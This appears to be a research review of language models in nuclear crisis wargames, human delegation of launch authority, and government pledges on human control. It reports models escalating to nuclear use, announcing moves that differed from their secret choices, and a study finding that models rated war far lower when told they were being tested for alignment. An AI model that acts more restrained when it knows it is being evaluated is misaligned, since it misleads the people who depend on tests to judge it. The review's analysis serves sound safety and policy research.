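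Unlike a real cabinet, the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when told to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Longer discussions led to more aggressive orders, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts.

The simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference to the orders, even when Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or every member as an aggressive sociopath. This is a serious problem for research on why leaders delegate, because several of the suspected causes depend on who the leader is. A ruler who fears a coup should behave differently from one who trusts the army, but these models would probably have issued the same orders in either role.

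### Nuclear use in 20 games out of 21

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

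In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The only exception was the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The models compare like this:

| Share of the model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
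| Threats of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because a rule that simulates accidents had escalated a less severe choice.

The 95 percent figure may be too high. It counts every action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, but two of the options above that level are only threats. Payne reports three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the true figure could be as low as 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent.

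The figure also counts games instead of decisions, and the games were long, at about 16 turns on average. In the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, 9 percent of the human teams' plans included nuclear use. If two teams had kept choosing at that rate for 16 turns, and each choice was independent of the others, the share of games with nuclear use would have been

1 − 0.91³² ≈ 0.95

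This is the same as the models' figure. People would probably have reached a lower total, because a cautious team tends to stay cautious and so real teams' choices wouldn't be independent. But the calculation shows that the models needn't have been unusually aggressive on any one turn. Payne's own counts imply that the models chose an action at this level in no more than about 11 percent of their decisions. No people played his game, so the models can't be compared with people directly.

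Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne told the models in one scenario that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But under these rules a concession usually lost territory and earned nothing in return, so refusing to concede may simply have been a good strategy.

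GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think, so the difference doesn't show that a shortage of time makes machines dangerous. A player who is losing on the last turn doesn't have to fear retaliation, whereas a real leader would have to live with the aftermath. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, including the one about striking first, so he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

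Payne made one of the two leaders cautious and deliberate, and the other unpredictable and willing to take risks. He reports that each model kept its own distinctive style whichever leader it played, and he takes this as a sign that the Cold War setting didn't dictate the results. The same result also suggests that newer models still have trouble standing in for particular people.

### Where does the escalation come from?

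Earlier models also escalated. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues simulated crises among eight countries run by AI. All five models they tested escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly during the simulations.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the texts the models learned from. Famous books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public documents would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

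League and Dawson suspect the design of the games instead. They put two AI-run nuclear powers, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The two sides avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, the crisis again ended peacefully, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

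League and Dawson ran each version of the game only a few times, and they say they don't know why their results differed from Payne's. Payne's models had both stronger goals and a menu of moves. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one version of one model, varying the goals and the menu separately. Having people play the same versions of the game would make that experiment much more useful, because it would show whether people also use nuclear weapons when told to win.

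The two explanations are compatible. A model given a goal may look for ways to win, and its training texts may make nuclear threats the obvious way. But computer players escalated before language models existed. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical work by Emery, who found that early American attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play and more nuclear use. Those programs hadn't learned from strategic texts, although their programmers may well have held similar ideas.

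Panda and Reddie think that calling games between models "wargames" is a category error, because wargames are for studying human judgment. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, help umpires assess moves and analyse transcripts. Cohen (2026) adds in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that people bring grudges and forget things, which makes a game more like a real conflict. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, so researchers should study both. That is a good reason to include AI advisers in games with human players, but it doesn't make a model a reliable substitute for a person.

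League and Dawson point out that a thousand games with one model measure its behaviour very precisely but don't show whether people would behave the same way, so running more games won't reveal the model's bias. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

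### When the people were more confrontational

In a game at George Mason University in December 2023, a council of nine people was more aggressive than a council simulated by GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how each council handled an adapted version of the Taiwan crisis. Members of the university's National Security Institute played China and responded to each council separately.

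The human council authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach a stranded American destroyer. It later ordered warships to escort merchant vessels through a Chinese blockade and imposed sweeping sanctions. The GPT-4 council told the ships to use force only if directly threatened, and relied mostly on diplomacy. China backed down in the humans' game but invaded two small islands held by Taiwan in GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also cautious in the larger comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, where it was more likely than experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

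This single game can't show that restraint invites attack. The people playing China were Americans, and they weren't fully separated from the human council's discussions, which may have made the council's threats more convincing. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have adopted some of GPT-4's ideas, such as planning for evacuations, if a staff member or an AI assistant had suggested them.

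*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a later George Mason game in which ChatGPT played Russia in an Arctic crisis against fifteen military representatives of NATO countries. ChatGPT blocked a Norwegian inspection with armed coast guard vessels and spread staged video, but it never made a direct nuclear threat. Its caution had a more obvious cause here, because the instructions included a penalty for escalation. Russia specialists who reviewed the game thought the real Kremlin would have been more volatile and more willing to make dramatic threats.

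Payne's models used nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded escalation, while ChatGPT avoided open conflict under Wolfe's instructions, which penalised escalation. The models and opponents differed too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it supports League and Dawson's suspicion. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also reports promising results from two simple measures to curb escalation, though only with one small model.

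### Checking the machine before giving it authority

Games between models are better suited to testing whether a machine would act as the person who delegated to it intended than to standing in for human leaders. For example, a leader who authorises retaliation only after a confirmed nuclear explosion would want to know what the system does when half its sensors fail. Officials could write their instructions, record in advance what the machine should do in several hundred simulated crises, and count how often it does something else.

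In an earlier game, GPT-3.5 became more willing to open fire after reading priorities that included avoiding escalation, which a president probably would not have intended. In the third version of League and Dawson's game, Red had a goal, and nuclear war followed. A leader who gives a machine a goal without clear limits could get a similar result.

Even a machine that makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*. It would therefore take about 300 tests without a mistake to support an error rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to support a rate below one in a thousand.

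Language models may also behave differently because they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to rate their willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." This sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell.

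The sentence also changed which factor affected the ratings most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12, mostly because the chance of success and public support mattered less. The models did not consistently give more weight to civilian deaths.

Few real tests would be so obviously tests, and rating a war is much simpler than managing a crisis. But the result suggests that a machine could look more restrained in testing than it would be in use, which is a dangerous error. Chupilkin recommends running such tests both with and without obvious signs of evaluation. If the results differ, a leader would be wise to assume that the machine would behave in the less restrained way in use.

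## How far can these results be trusted?

Several experiments give good evidence about when people follow a machine's wrong advice. The main question is how often real leaders would let a machine launch a nuclear weapon, and what would make them more likely to, and no study answers it reliably. Most of the studies measured something other than delegation, and those that came closest had few teams and no sitting heads of government.

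### Did anyone measure delegation?

To measure delegation, researchers have to offer people the choice of letting a machine act without a further human decision, and record whether they take it. The main studies compare with that standard like this:

| Study | What participants did | How close it came to delegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Crisis Wargame | Wrote a cabinet's plan for a crisis | Teams could delegate, but only by writing it in |
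| Carrier game near Taiwan | Recommended orders, one of which was "auto-fire" | Close, though the president made the decision |
| Estonia experiments | Reacted to Russia's automated threat | Measured the target's fear, not the choice to automate |
| CSIS games | Chose how to attack a rival that had AI | Nobody had to decide how much freedom to give their own AI |
| Aircraft and drone experiments | Kept or changed an answer after hearing advice | Measured deference |
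| Die-roll and visual-puzzle experiments | Chose whether an agent would act for them | Real delegation, with little money at stake |

The participants who actually delegated decisions did so in dice and puzzle tasks, while those who considered war were mostly doing something other than delegating.

In the International Crisis Wargame, Schneider and colleagues meant to count predelegation and automation among their outcomes, but neither was among the sixteen actions listed on the form that teams filled out. A team that discussed automation and rejected it would have handed in the same form as a team that never thought of it. This makes it hard to say how common the idea was, and impossible to say how often teams rejected it.

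A written plan is also not quite a decision, because no team had to specify which sensor readings would trigger a launch or who could switch the system off. Two of the four quoted plans involve telling the enemy about the arrangement, which a cabinet can do without building anything, so some of these teams may have been planning a bluff.

### Did the treatment cause the result?

The International Crisis Wargame randomly assigned some teams a vulnerable network, so differences between the groups in nuclear alerts and nuclear use are decent evidence of the vulnerability's effect. The published results don't show whether it also made teams more likely to delegate, because they don't include the number of teams that delegated in each group. All four of the quoted plans came from teams with vulnerable networks, but a cabinet facing an invasion and a possible nuclear strike might loosen its control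 over the weapons even if its network were sound.

The missing numbers could change the conclusion, as an invented example shows. In the second scenario, 49 teams had a vulnerable network and 48 had a sound one. Suppose six of the teams with a vulnerable network predelegated or automated. If none of the other teams did, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 3 percent of the time, and the vulnerability would be the likely cause. If three of the others did, the smaller gap would arise by chance about half the time. Recounting the plans could show which case is closer to the truth.

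Random assignment also helps less when players don't accept what they have read. Almost a third of the teams without a cyber exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway, so the group meant to show how teams plan without an exploit included some that planned as if they had one.

Some other studies, including the Estonia experiments and Payne's games between language models, changed several things at once. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with the cleanest design, because they varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training separately.

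Even a well-controlled experiment may not show why players made their choices. Their survey answers help a little, but players write them afterwards, often in half a sentence.

### How much can 24 teams show?

The International Crisis Wargame is large for a wargame and small for an experiment. Suppose that 6 of the 29 or so teams in one group used nuclear weapons, which is 21 percent. If the organisers could run the game with thousands of similar teams, the share might turn out to be quite different. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of shares that fit the result reasonably well. One standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is

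(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share observed, *n* is the number of teams and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.207 and *n* = 29, the interval runs from about 10 to 38 percent. Nuclear use could be fairly rare among such teams, or more than a third of them might choose it.

The real groups were smaller, because some teams played only the first scenario. According to Schneider and colleagues, the second scenario was played by 26 teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability, 24 with only the exploit, 23 with only the vulnerability and 24 with neither. The 21 percent for the exploit-only group must be 5 teams of 24, which widens the interval to 9 to 40 percent. None of the 23 vulnerability-only teams used nuclear weapons, but the same formula gives an interval of 0 to 14 percent, so the result doesn't show that such cabinets never would.

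About eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, compared with none of the 47 without one. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. But among the teams with an exploit, five of the 24 that were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with about three of the 26 that were. Chance would produce a gap that large nearly half the time, so the results are not good evidence that being vulnerable made teams with an exploit less likely to use nuclear weapons.

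These calculations assume that each team decided independently. Schneider and colleagues saw no collaboration between teams that shared a room, but teams in the same session heard the same briefing and often came from the same institution. The two plans most likely to describe a machine, the "dead hand" and the "autonomous level", both came from the online session of May 27, 2020, according to the codes printed beside the quotations. This may be a coincidence, since sixteen teams took part, more than in any other session that played the second scenario, or somebody may have asked a question in the opening briefing that gave several participants the idea.

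Most of the other studies of crises are smaller still. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) cites an estimate that the average study in political science has only an 11 percent chance of detecting the effect it is testing for. A study with so little statistical power usually misses the effect, and when it does detect one, it tends to overestimate the size, because only an unusually large difference reaches statistical significance. That is a reason to be careful with the nine-point drop in support among 117 MPs, and even more careful with the one significant result from CSIS's 29 players.

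A study would need about 200 teams in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent in the share of teams that automate. Schneider and colleagues needed two years to collect data from 115 teams.

### Would real leaders do the same?

No real lives were at stake in these games. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios when nobody has used one since 1945, and thinks that scenarios leave out the political difficulty of crossing that threshold. If he is right, games make nuclear use look too easy. It is harder to guess how the lack of real stakes affects delegation. Players might automate too readily because a false launch does them no harm, or too rarely because they don't fear being killed before they can give an order.

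Public opinion is part of that political setting, and game cabinets mostly don't have to face it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment in which British parliamentarians and British and American government employees were more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear adversary when the public supported it. Voters might have an equally strong influence on a leader considering handing the launch decision to a machine, but none of the games included voters.

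The International Crisis Wargame also had no live opponent, and each scenario lasted a single move. Schneider and colleagues worried that players would treat it as a one-off, but were partly reassured because many of the players' written plans had the form "if Other State does this, we would do that", and some teams saved their exploit for later. But the game could not test the dangers of delegation, which arise in later moves, when an opponent might misread an announced dead hand as preparation for a first strike or the machine might go wrong.

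The extreme cyber threat probably made delegation more attractive than it would be to a cabinet with only slight doubts about its network. The options a game lists can also raise or lower the rate of delegation. The list of sixteen actions in the International Crisis Wargame probably led players to mention automation too rarely, since people tend to choose from the options they are given. The carrier game made "auto-fire" seem acceptable to recommend by listing it among its orders, and the sample plan in Schneider's successor game did the same for predelegation. A difference in the rate of delegation between any two of these games could come entirely from their written materials.

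Finally, the players were unpaid volunteers. Some were attending events that paid them to be there, and some came because an advertisement mentioned new technology. Players also had different countries in mind. Those in the game are fictional, partly so that officials could play without fear of revealing secrets, but 59 percent of players said they had thought of a real one, with answers ranging from India and Pakistan to Venezuela.

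Who plays can greatly affect a game's result. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how two divisions of the RAND Corporation, the American think tank, ran rival nuclear games in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch and the social scientists held back, though both groups worked for the same employer on the same problem. A game with players from only one profession could therefore be very misleading. The International Crisis Wargame reduces this risk somewhat by including officers, students, diplomats and engineers.

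### The case for games

The usual reply is that players get absorbed and stop treating the exercise as a game. Schneider and colleagues quote Schelling, from a report on two games that American officials played in early 1966, saying that participants came to see the crisis as "either real or as one that could be real". Schelling was not neutral, since he had defended crisis games in 1964 in an exchange of drafts with two RAND colleagues, Robert Levine and William Jones, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine thought the argument was still unsettled 27 years later and republished it as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). Schelling's observation may well be right, but a player can find a crisis believable without being frightened by it.

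Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue more broadly that games have more "ecological validity" than other methods, meaning that people behave in them more as they would in the real world. As Tecott summarises it, they give four reasons: games absorb people more than surveys do, expert players resemble decision-makers more than typical survey respondents do, players argue with one another as real advisers would, and players face the consequences of their choices.

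The third reason is probably the strongest. One player in the International Crisis Wargame reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. In a survey, that person would have counted as a vote for nuclear use. The fourth reason hardly applies to this game, where a team's plan had no consequences.

Tecott accepts much of this but points out that being more realistic than a survey is a low bar. She also thinks a result might depend on the particular route to war that the players read about. She sees a tension in the advice that researchers should use games to explain decisions rather than predict them, because a game that identifies what causes a decision should also improve predictions of it, at least probabilistic ones.

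The argument is hard to settle with historical evidence. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, made the right kind of check when they compared escalation in three RAND games with escalation in real crises. But there is no set of real leaders who faced a choice about automatic launch, some with good command links and some without. Booth and Reddie (2026) also point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that the most successful threats leave no evidence, so if a dead hand had prevented an attack, nobody could prove it.

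### Do officials react like everyone else?

The lack of real leaders matters less if ordinary people respond as leaders do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people. Only 19 of 162 comparisons (12 percent) showed a significant difference in how the two groups responded, after a correction for the number of comparisons. The two groups' foreign-policy opinions were also closely correlated once he adjusted for demographic differences such as age and education.

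Guntermann and Lenz reran the analysis and found it robust, but they doubt that it shows as much as it seems to. Very few of the treatments had a significant effect, only 28 on the public and 30 on elites. Two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike, even if they would react differently to one that caught their attention. Among the 30 treatments that affected elites, the two groups responded differently to 19, or 63 percent.

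That figure is probably too high. Selecting cases with a large effect on elites also selects cases where chance exaggerated that effect, and therefore the gap between elites and the public. Guntermann and Lenz themselves think 30 cases are too few for a strong conclusion. Nobody knows how often elites and the public differ when a treatment really works.

Elites and the public may differ more on nuclear weapons than on most subjects. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, notes that surveys find public support for nuclear use is high and easy to change, and argues that this is partly because most people rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. If so, people who work on the subject should be harder to sway. This fits reasonably well with the different reactions of MPs and citizens to Russia's automated threat, and with the West Point cadets' greater resistance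 to bad advice.

Games with volunteers deserve more trust when they compare how often two groups automate than when they estimate the percentage for either group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of ordinary teams automate when their network is sound and 40 percent when it is vulnerable, while for real cabinets the figures are 2 and 12 percent. An experiment on ordinary teams would correctly find that vulnerability raises automation by ten percentage points, but would greatly overestimate how often cabinets automate. Kertzer's comparisons of treatment effects are mostly about whether experiments get such differences right.

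Even that can fail if real leaders refuse to consider automation at all. Almost none would then automate with a sound network, and a vulnerable network may not change that.

### What a single conversation can reveal

Some people who run wargames don't want them to become experiments. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) write from the US Naval War College, which has used games since 1887. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, they say they think that asking a wargame for statistics misunderstands the method, like faulting a historian for not running a regression. They see the value in how players reason when something unexpected happens. Rautenbach disagrees and wants governments to pay for simplified games that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI advice. He compares these games to chess, in which strict rules still leave plenty of room for invention.

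Both are right about different questions. To learn whether a weak command link makes cabinets hand decisions to machines, researchers need many teams and a comparison group. A tabletop exercise has neither. If everyone ends up worried about haste, it may be because the handout mentioned it, and researchers can't rerun the same session without that sentence to find out.

But a single conversation can reveal an option the organisers had not thought of, and the option is real even if the experienced officer who proposes it is unusual. The best evidence for this comes from the International Crisis Wargame, where teams raised delegation in the free-text part of the form. Similarly, the reaction of Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts to their AI assistant shows that an experiment should vary whether leaders can question the machine, which might not have been obvious beforehand.

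Compton and colleagues quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. His remark is better evidence that games produce many possibilities than that they give foresight, since people who imagine enough different wars will have imagined most of the real one. The games couldn't show which possibility was likely. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly argues that much of the value of a game played once or twice lies in how players reach their decisions, as well as in what they decide.

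### A study that would test delegation

Organisers could use the two methods in sequence. They would first run a few tabletop exercises with former officials to find out what arrangements people propose when nobody gives them a list. They would then run an experiment in which every team has to choose between predelegation, automation and retained control (where nothing happens if the leader's order doesn't get through). The form would describe each option in full and avoid ambiguous phrases like "dead hand".

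Before seeing the options, each team would write down in its own words what it wanted to do about launch authority, so that researchers could tell which ideas were the team's own and which came from the form. The briefing would say that the commanders and the machine were equally likely to launch by mistake, so a team that preferred the machine would have some reason other than a guess about its reliability.

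The organisers would separately vary three things: whether the command link was secure or likely to fail, whether leaders could expect six or thirty minutes' warning of an attack, and whether an intelligence report described the missile officers as reliable or as divided, with some likely to refuse an order. All teams would have the same time to plan, because the argument for automation concerns the warning leaders expect to get, not how rushed the planning meeting is.

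The suspected motives predict different patterns. If an insecure link matters, teams that have one should move away from retained control, and many should choose predelegation. If distrust matters, teams with divided officers should skip predelegation and choose automation, since retained control would also rely on those officers to carry out the leader's order. Short warning might favor either alternative to retained control. But if it pushes teams toward automation even when the link is secure and the officers are loyal, that would be the first good evidence from a crisis game that haste makes people hand over the decision.

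Three factors with two levels each make eight groups, so 400 teams would leave only 50 in each group, but every team would count in all three comparisons. Half of the teams would have a weak link and half a secure one, and warning and loyalty would be split the same way. Each comparison would be 200 teams against 200, enough to detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Detecting an equally large interaction, such as short warning having an effect ten points larger when the link is weak, would take about four times as many teams.

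Four hundred teams of five would require 2,000 people, which looks practical if they play online. The online session of the International Crisis Wargame brought together 75 players in 16 teams, and 25 sessions of that size would be enough. Online players may be less absorbed than people around a table, so some sessions should take place in person as a check. Some teams should also consist of former ministers, senior officers and their advisers. There would be few such teams, so comparing them with the other players would reveal only a large difference, which is the kind most worth knowing about.

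Every team would know from the start that the game would continue against a live opponent after they made their choice, and that umpires would roll dice to decide whether a launch system misfired. It would still not be a real crisis, but a team that switched on the machine would at least have to wait to find out whether it misfired.

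## Which ways of keeping humans in control does the evidence support?

No experiment or crisis game has shown that any safeguard keeps leaders from handing a launch decision to a machine. The best evidence is about machine advice, where people copy the machine's mistakes less often if they have to commit to their own answer first. There is some indirect evidence for secure command links, but only arguments for most other measures. Governments have mostly promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear use without explaining how.

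### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only that decision, so both countries remain free to use AI for warning, planning and choosing targets. It doesn't clearly rule out an automatic response, since a leader who switches on a system that responds automatically could claim to have made the decision then.

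Other nuclear states have made similar promises, which the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects. The wording varies considerably:

| Country | Promise |
| --- | --- |
| United States | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (May 2026) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" (2026) |
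| China | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems (November 2025) |
| Britain and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (August 2022) |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

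The association lists no promise from Israel or North Korea. Russia's statement is a change, since Schwartz and Horowitz had chosen Russia for their Estonia experiments partly because it had made no public commitment. But Russia was describing its existing practice, and Perimeter would probably fit that description as long as a duty officer takes the last step. Perimeter might satisfy most of the other promises too.

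American law is narrower than what the United States has promised. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. A president who did whatever a machine recommended would still meet that requirement, as long as people carried out the order. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean a human in the loop. In his June memorandum, the president told the department to adopt AI faster and to revise the directive so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

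The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on December 1, demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, not just of the launch decision. It also urges nuclear states to publish doctrines stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state supported it. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

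These votes don't show that the nuclear states want automatic launch. Britain and France voted against a text that took note of their own promise, but they may have disliked its passages on eliminating nuclear weapons or its request to publish their doctrines. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation explained its vote against a broader resolution on military AI by saying it feared the resolution would lead to "a global governance regime". A government can object to international oversight and still insist on human control at home.

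Diplomacy has added little this year. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any one country can block a deal because the talks work by consensus. In early December, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep theirs under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), but those 75 countries have no launch authority of their own to delegate.

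### Turning the principle into safeguards

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, *Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that governments need cooperative security agreements to turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. Otherwise, human launch authority may mean little once AI is part of the system.

In July, the association's director had proposed in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) that AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority. He would also bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a war. Nuclear states would report regularly to a group of government experts on how they use AI in their command systems and what they have done to reduce the risks.

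Physical separation is the most concrete of these ideas. It would stop a faulty warning program from launching anything by itself, and engineers could inspect the connection. But a president could still believe the program's false warning that an attack was under way.

Rivals would find separation very hard to verify. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but it can't show whether a warning program is connected to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify that others keep humans in control. Reports to an expert group would help only if governments told the truth, though even an incomplete report might force officials to find out what their own systems do.

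In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear states on putting the principle into practice. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons might have better prospects than other kinds of nuclear agreement. But the prospects for those other kinds are poor, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February without a successor.

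### Is a human in the loop enough?

Kimball calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", because a person can hold the final decision and still do little more than approve what a machine has prepared. An AI system might select which sensor readings reach the president and then list possible responses. A president who picked one would keep the American promise, even if the list left out waiting for better information. Kimball also quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that merging many sources into one picture may give leaders "false confidence" in it.

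The experiments on advice support this objection, because even the West Point cadets, who resisted wrong advice better than the public did, sometimes followed it. The false report about a Chinese ship shows that the mistake can also occur before the person with authority sees anything.

Keating also describes the first day of the war with Iran, when the United States struck 1,000 targets. One was an elementary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, mostly children. The likely cause was outdated data, though the Maven targeting system's role is still disputed. Palantir, which makes Maven, later changed it to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. That was probably a better remedy than adding another officer to approve the list, because the officer would have been looking at the same old data.

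How much a human check helps depends largely on what the person can see besides the machine's output. Suppose 1 percent of a warning system's attack alerts are false. An officer with separate sensors who catches nine in ten of these would cut the rate to 0.1 percent. An officer who sees only the system's summary and catches one in ten would cut it to 0.9 percent, which is nine times as high, although both arrangements have a human in the loop.

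A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes that, instead of focusing on human control, states agree on the highest acceptable probability of an accidental launch and hold their command systems to it, whoever or whatever makes the decision. One advantage is that the limit would cover human mistakes as well as the machine's. But it would be hard to show that a system met the limit. To support a claim that fewer than one alert in 10,000 leads to an accidental launch, testers would need about 30,000 independent simulated alerts without a failure. Software could run through that many, but a crew that handled ten a day would need more than eight years. The simulated alerts would also have to resemble real ones, and there are no real attacks to model them on.

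AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments have little wish to let machines launch nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to give up important decisions. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. If that is right, promises not to let machines launch mostly forbid something no one intends to do, and AI's influence on human decisions matters more. The argument is convincing for ordinary times, but weaker for a leader who expects to be dead or out of contact within the hour and so is about to lose that authority anyway.

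### Could AI give leaders more time?

Some experts think AI could strengthen human control. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that, if used properly, AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that AI could process satellite and radar data faster, giving leaders more time to decide.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a similar case for using AI to give advice. A president today may have only a few minutes to choose a response to a nuclear attack. An AI tool could compare options designed for the situation, including the civilian harm each would cause, in more detail than people could in that time. The Forum accepts that the decision might still be worse than one made over hours or days with many human advisers, but it is comparing the decision with one made by a rushed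 president who has neither the time nor the advisers.

Kimball would forbid AI from revising nuclear targets during a war, but the Forum thinks a president might choose better with roughly that kind of help. AI in early warning is easier to agree on, since a government could adopt it and still follow Kimball's advice to keep it physically separate from launch authority.

No crisis game seems to have measured whether such tools save time or improve decisions. A faster warning system might save two minutes, but leaders might then spend three asking why they should believe it. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts had many questions for their imaginary assistant. Speed can also help the attacker. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* predicts that warfare with AI will leave less time for human judgment, so a rival's AI could cancel out the time a country gains from its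 own.

### Which measures have a test behind them?

Each proposed safeguard addresses only some of the reasons for delegating. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Measure | What it addresses | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command networks that survive attack | Fear of losing contact | Indirect, from a crisis game |
| Forces that can ride out a strike | Shortage of time, fear of acting second | Inferred |
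| Predelegation to officers | Fear of losing contact or being killed | Players proposed it, but no game tested its safety |
| Training and tested systems | Misplaced trust in machines | Mixed results from experiments and one crisis game |
| Answering before seeing the machine's advice | Unnoticed deference | Tested with logic puzzles |
| A ban on switching on automatic launch | Panic, the wish to make a threat believable | Inferred |
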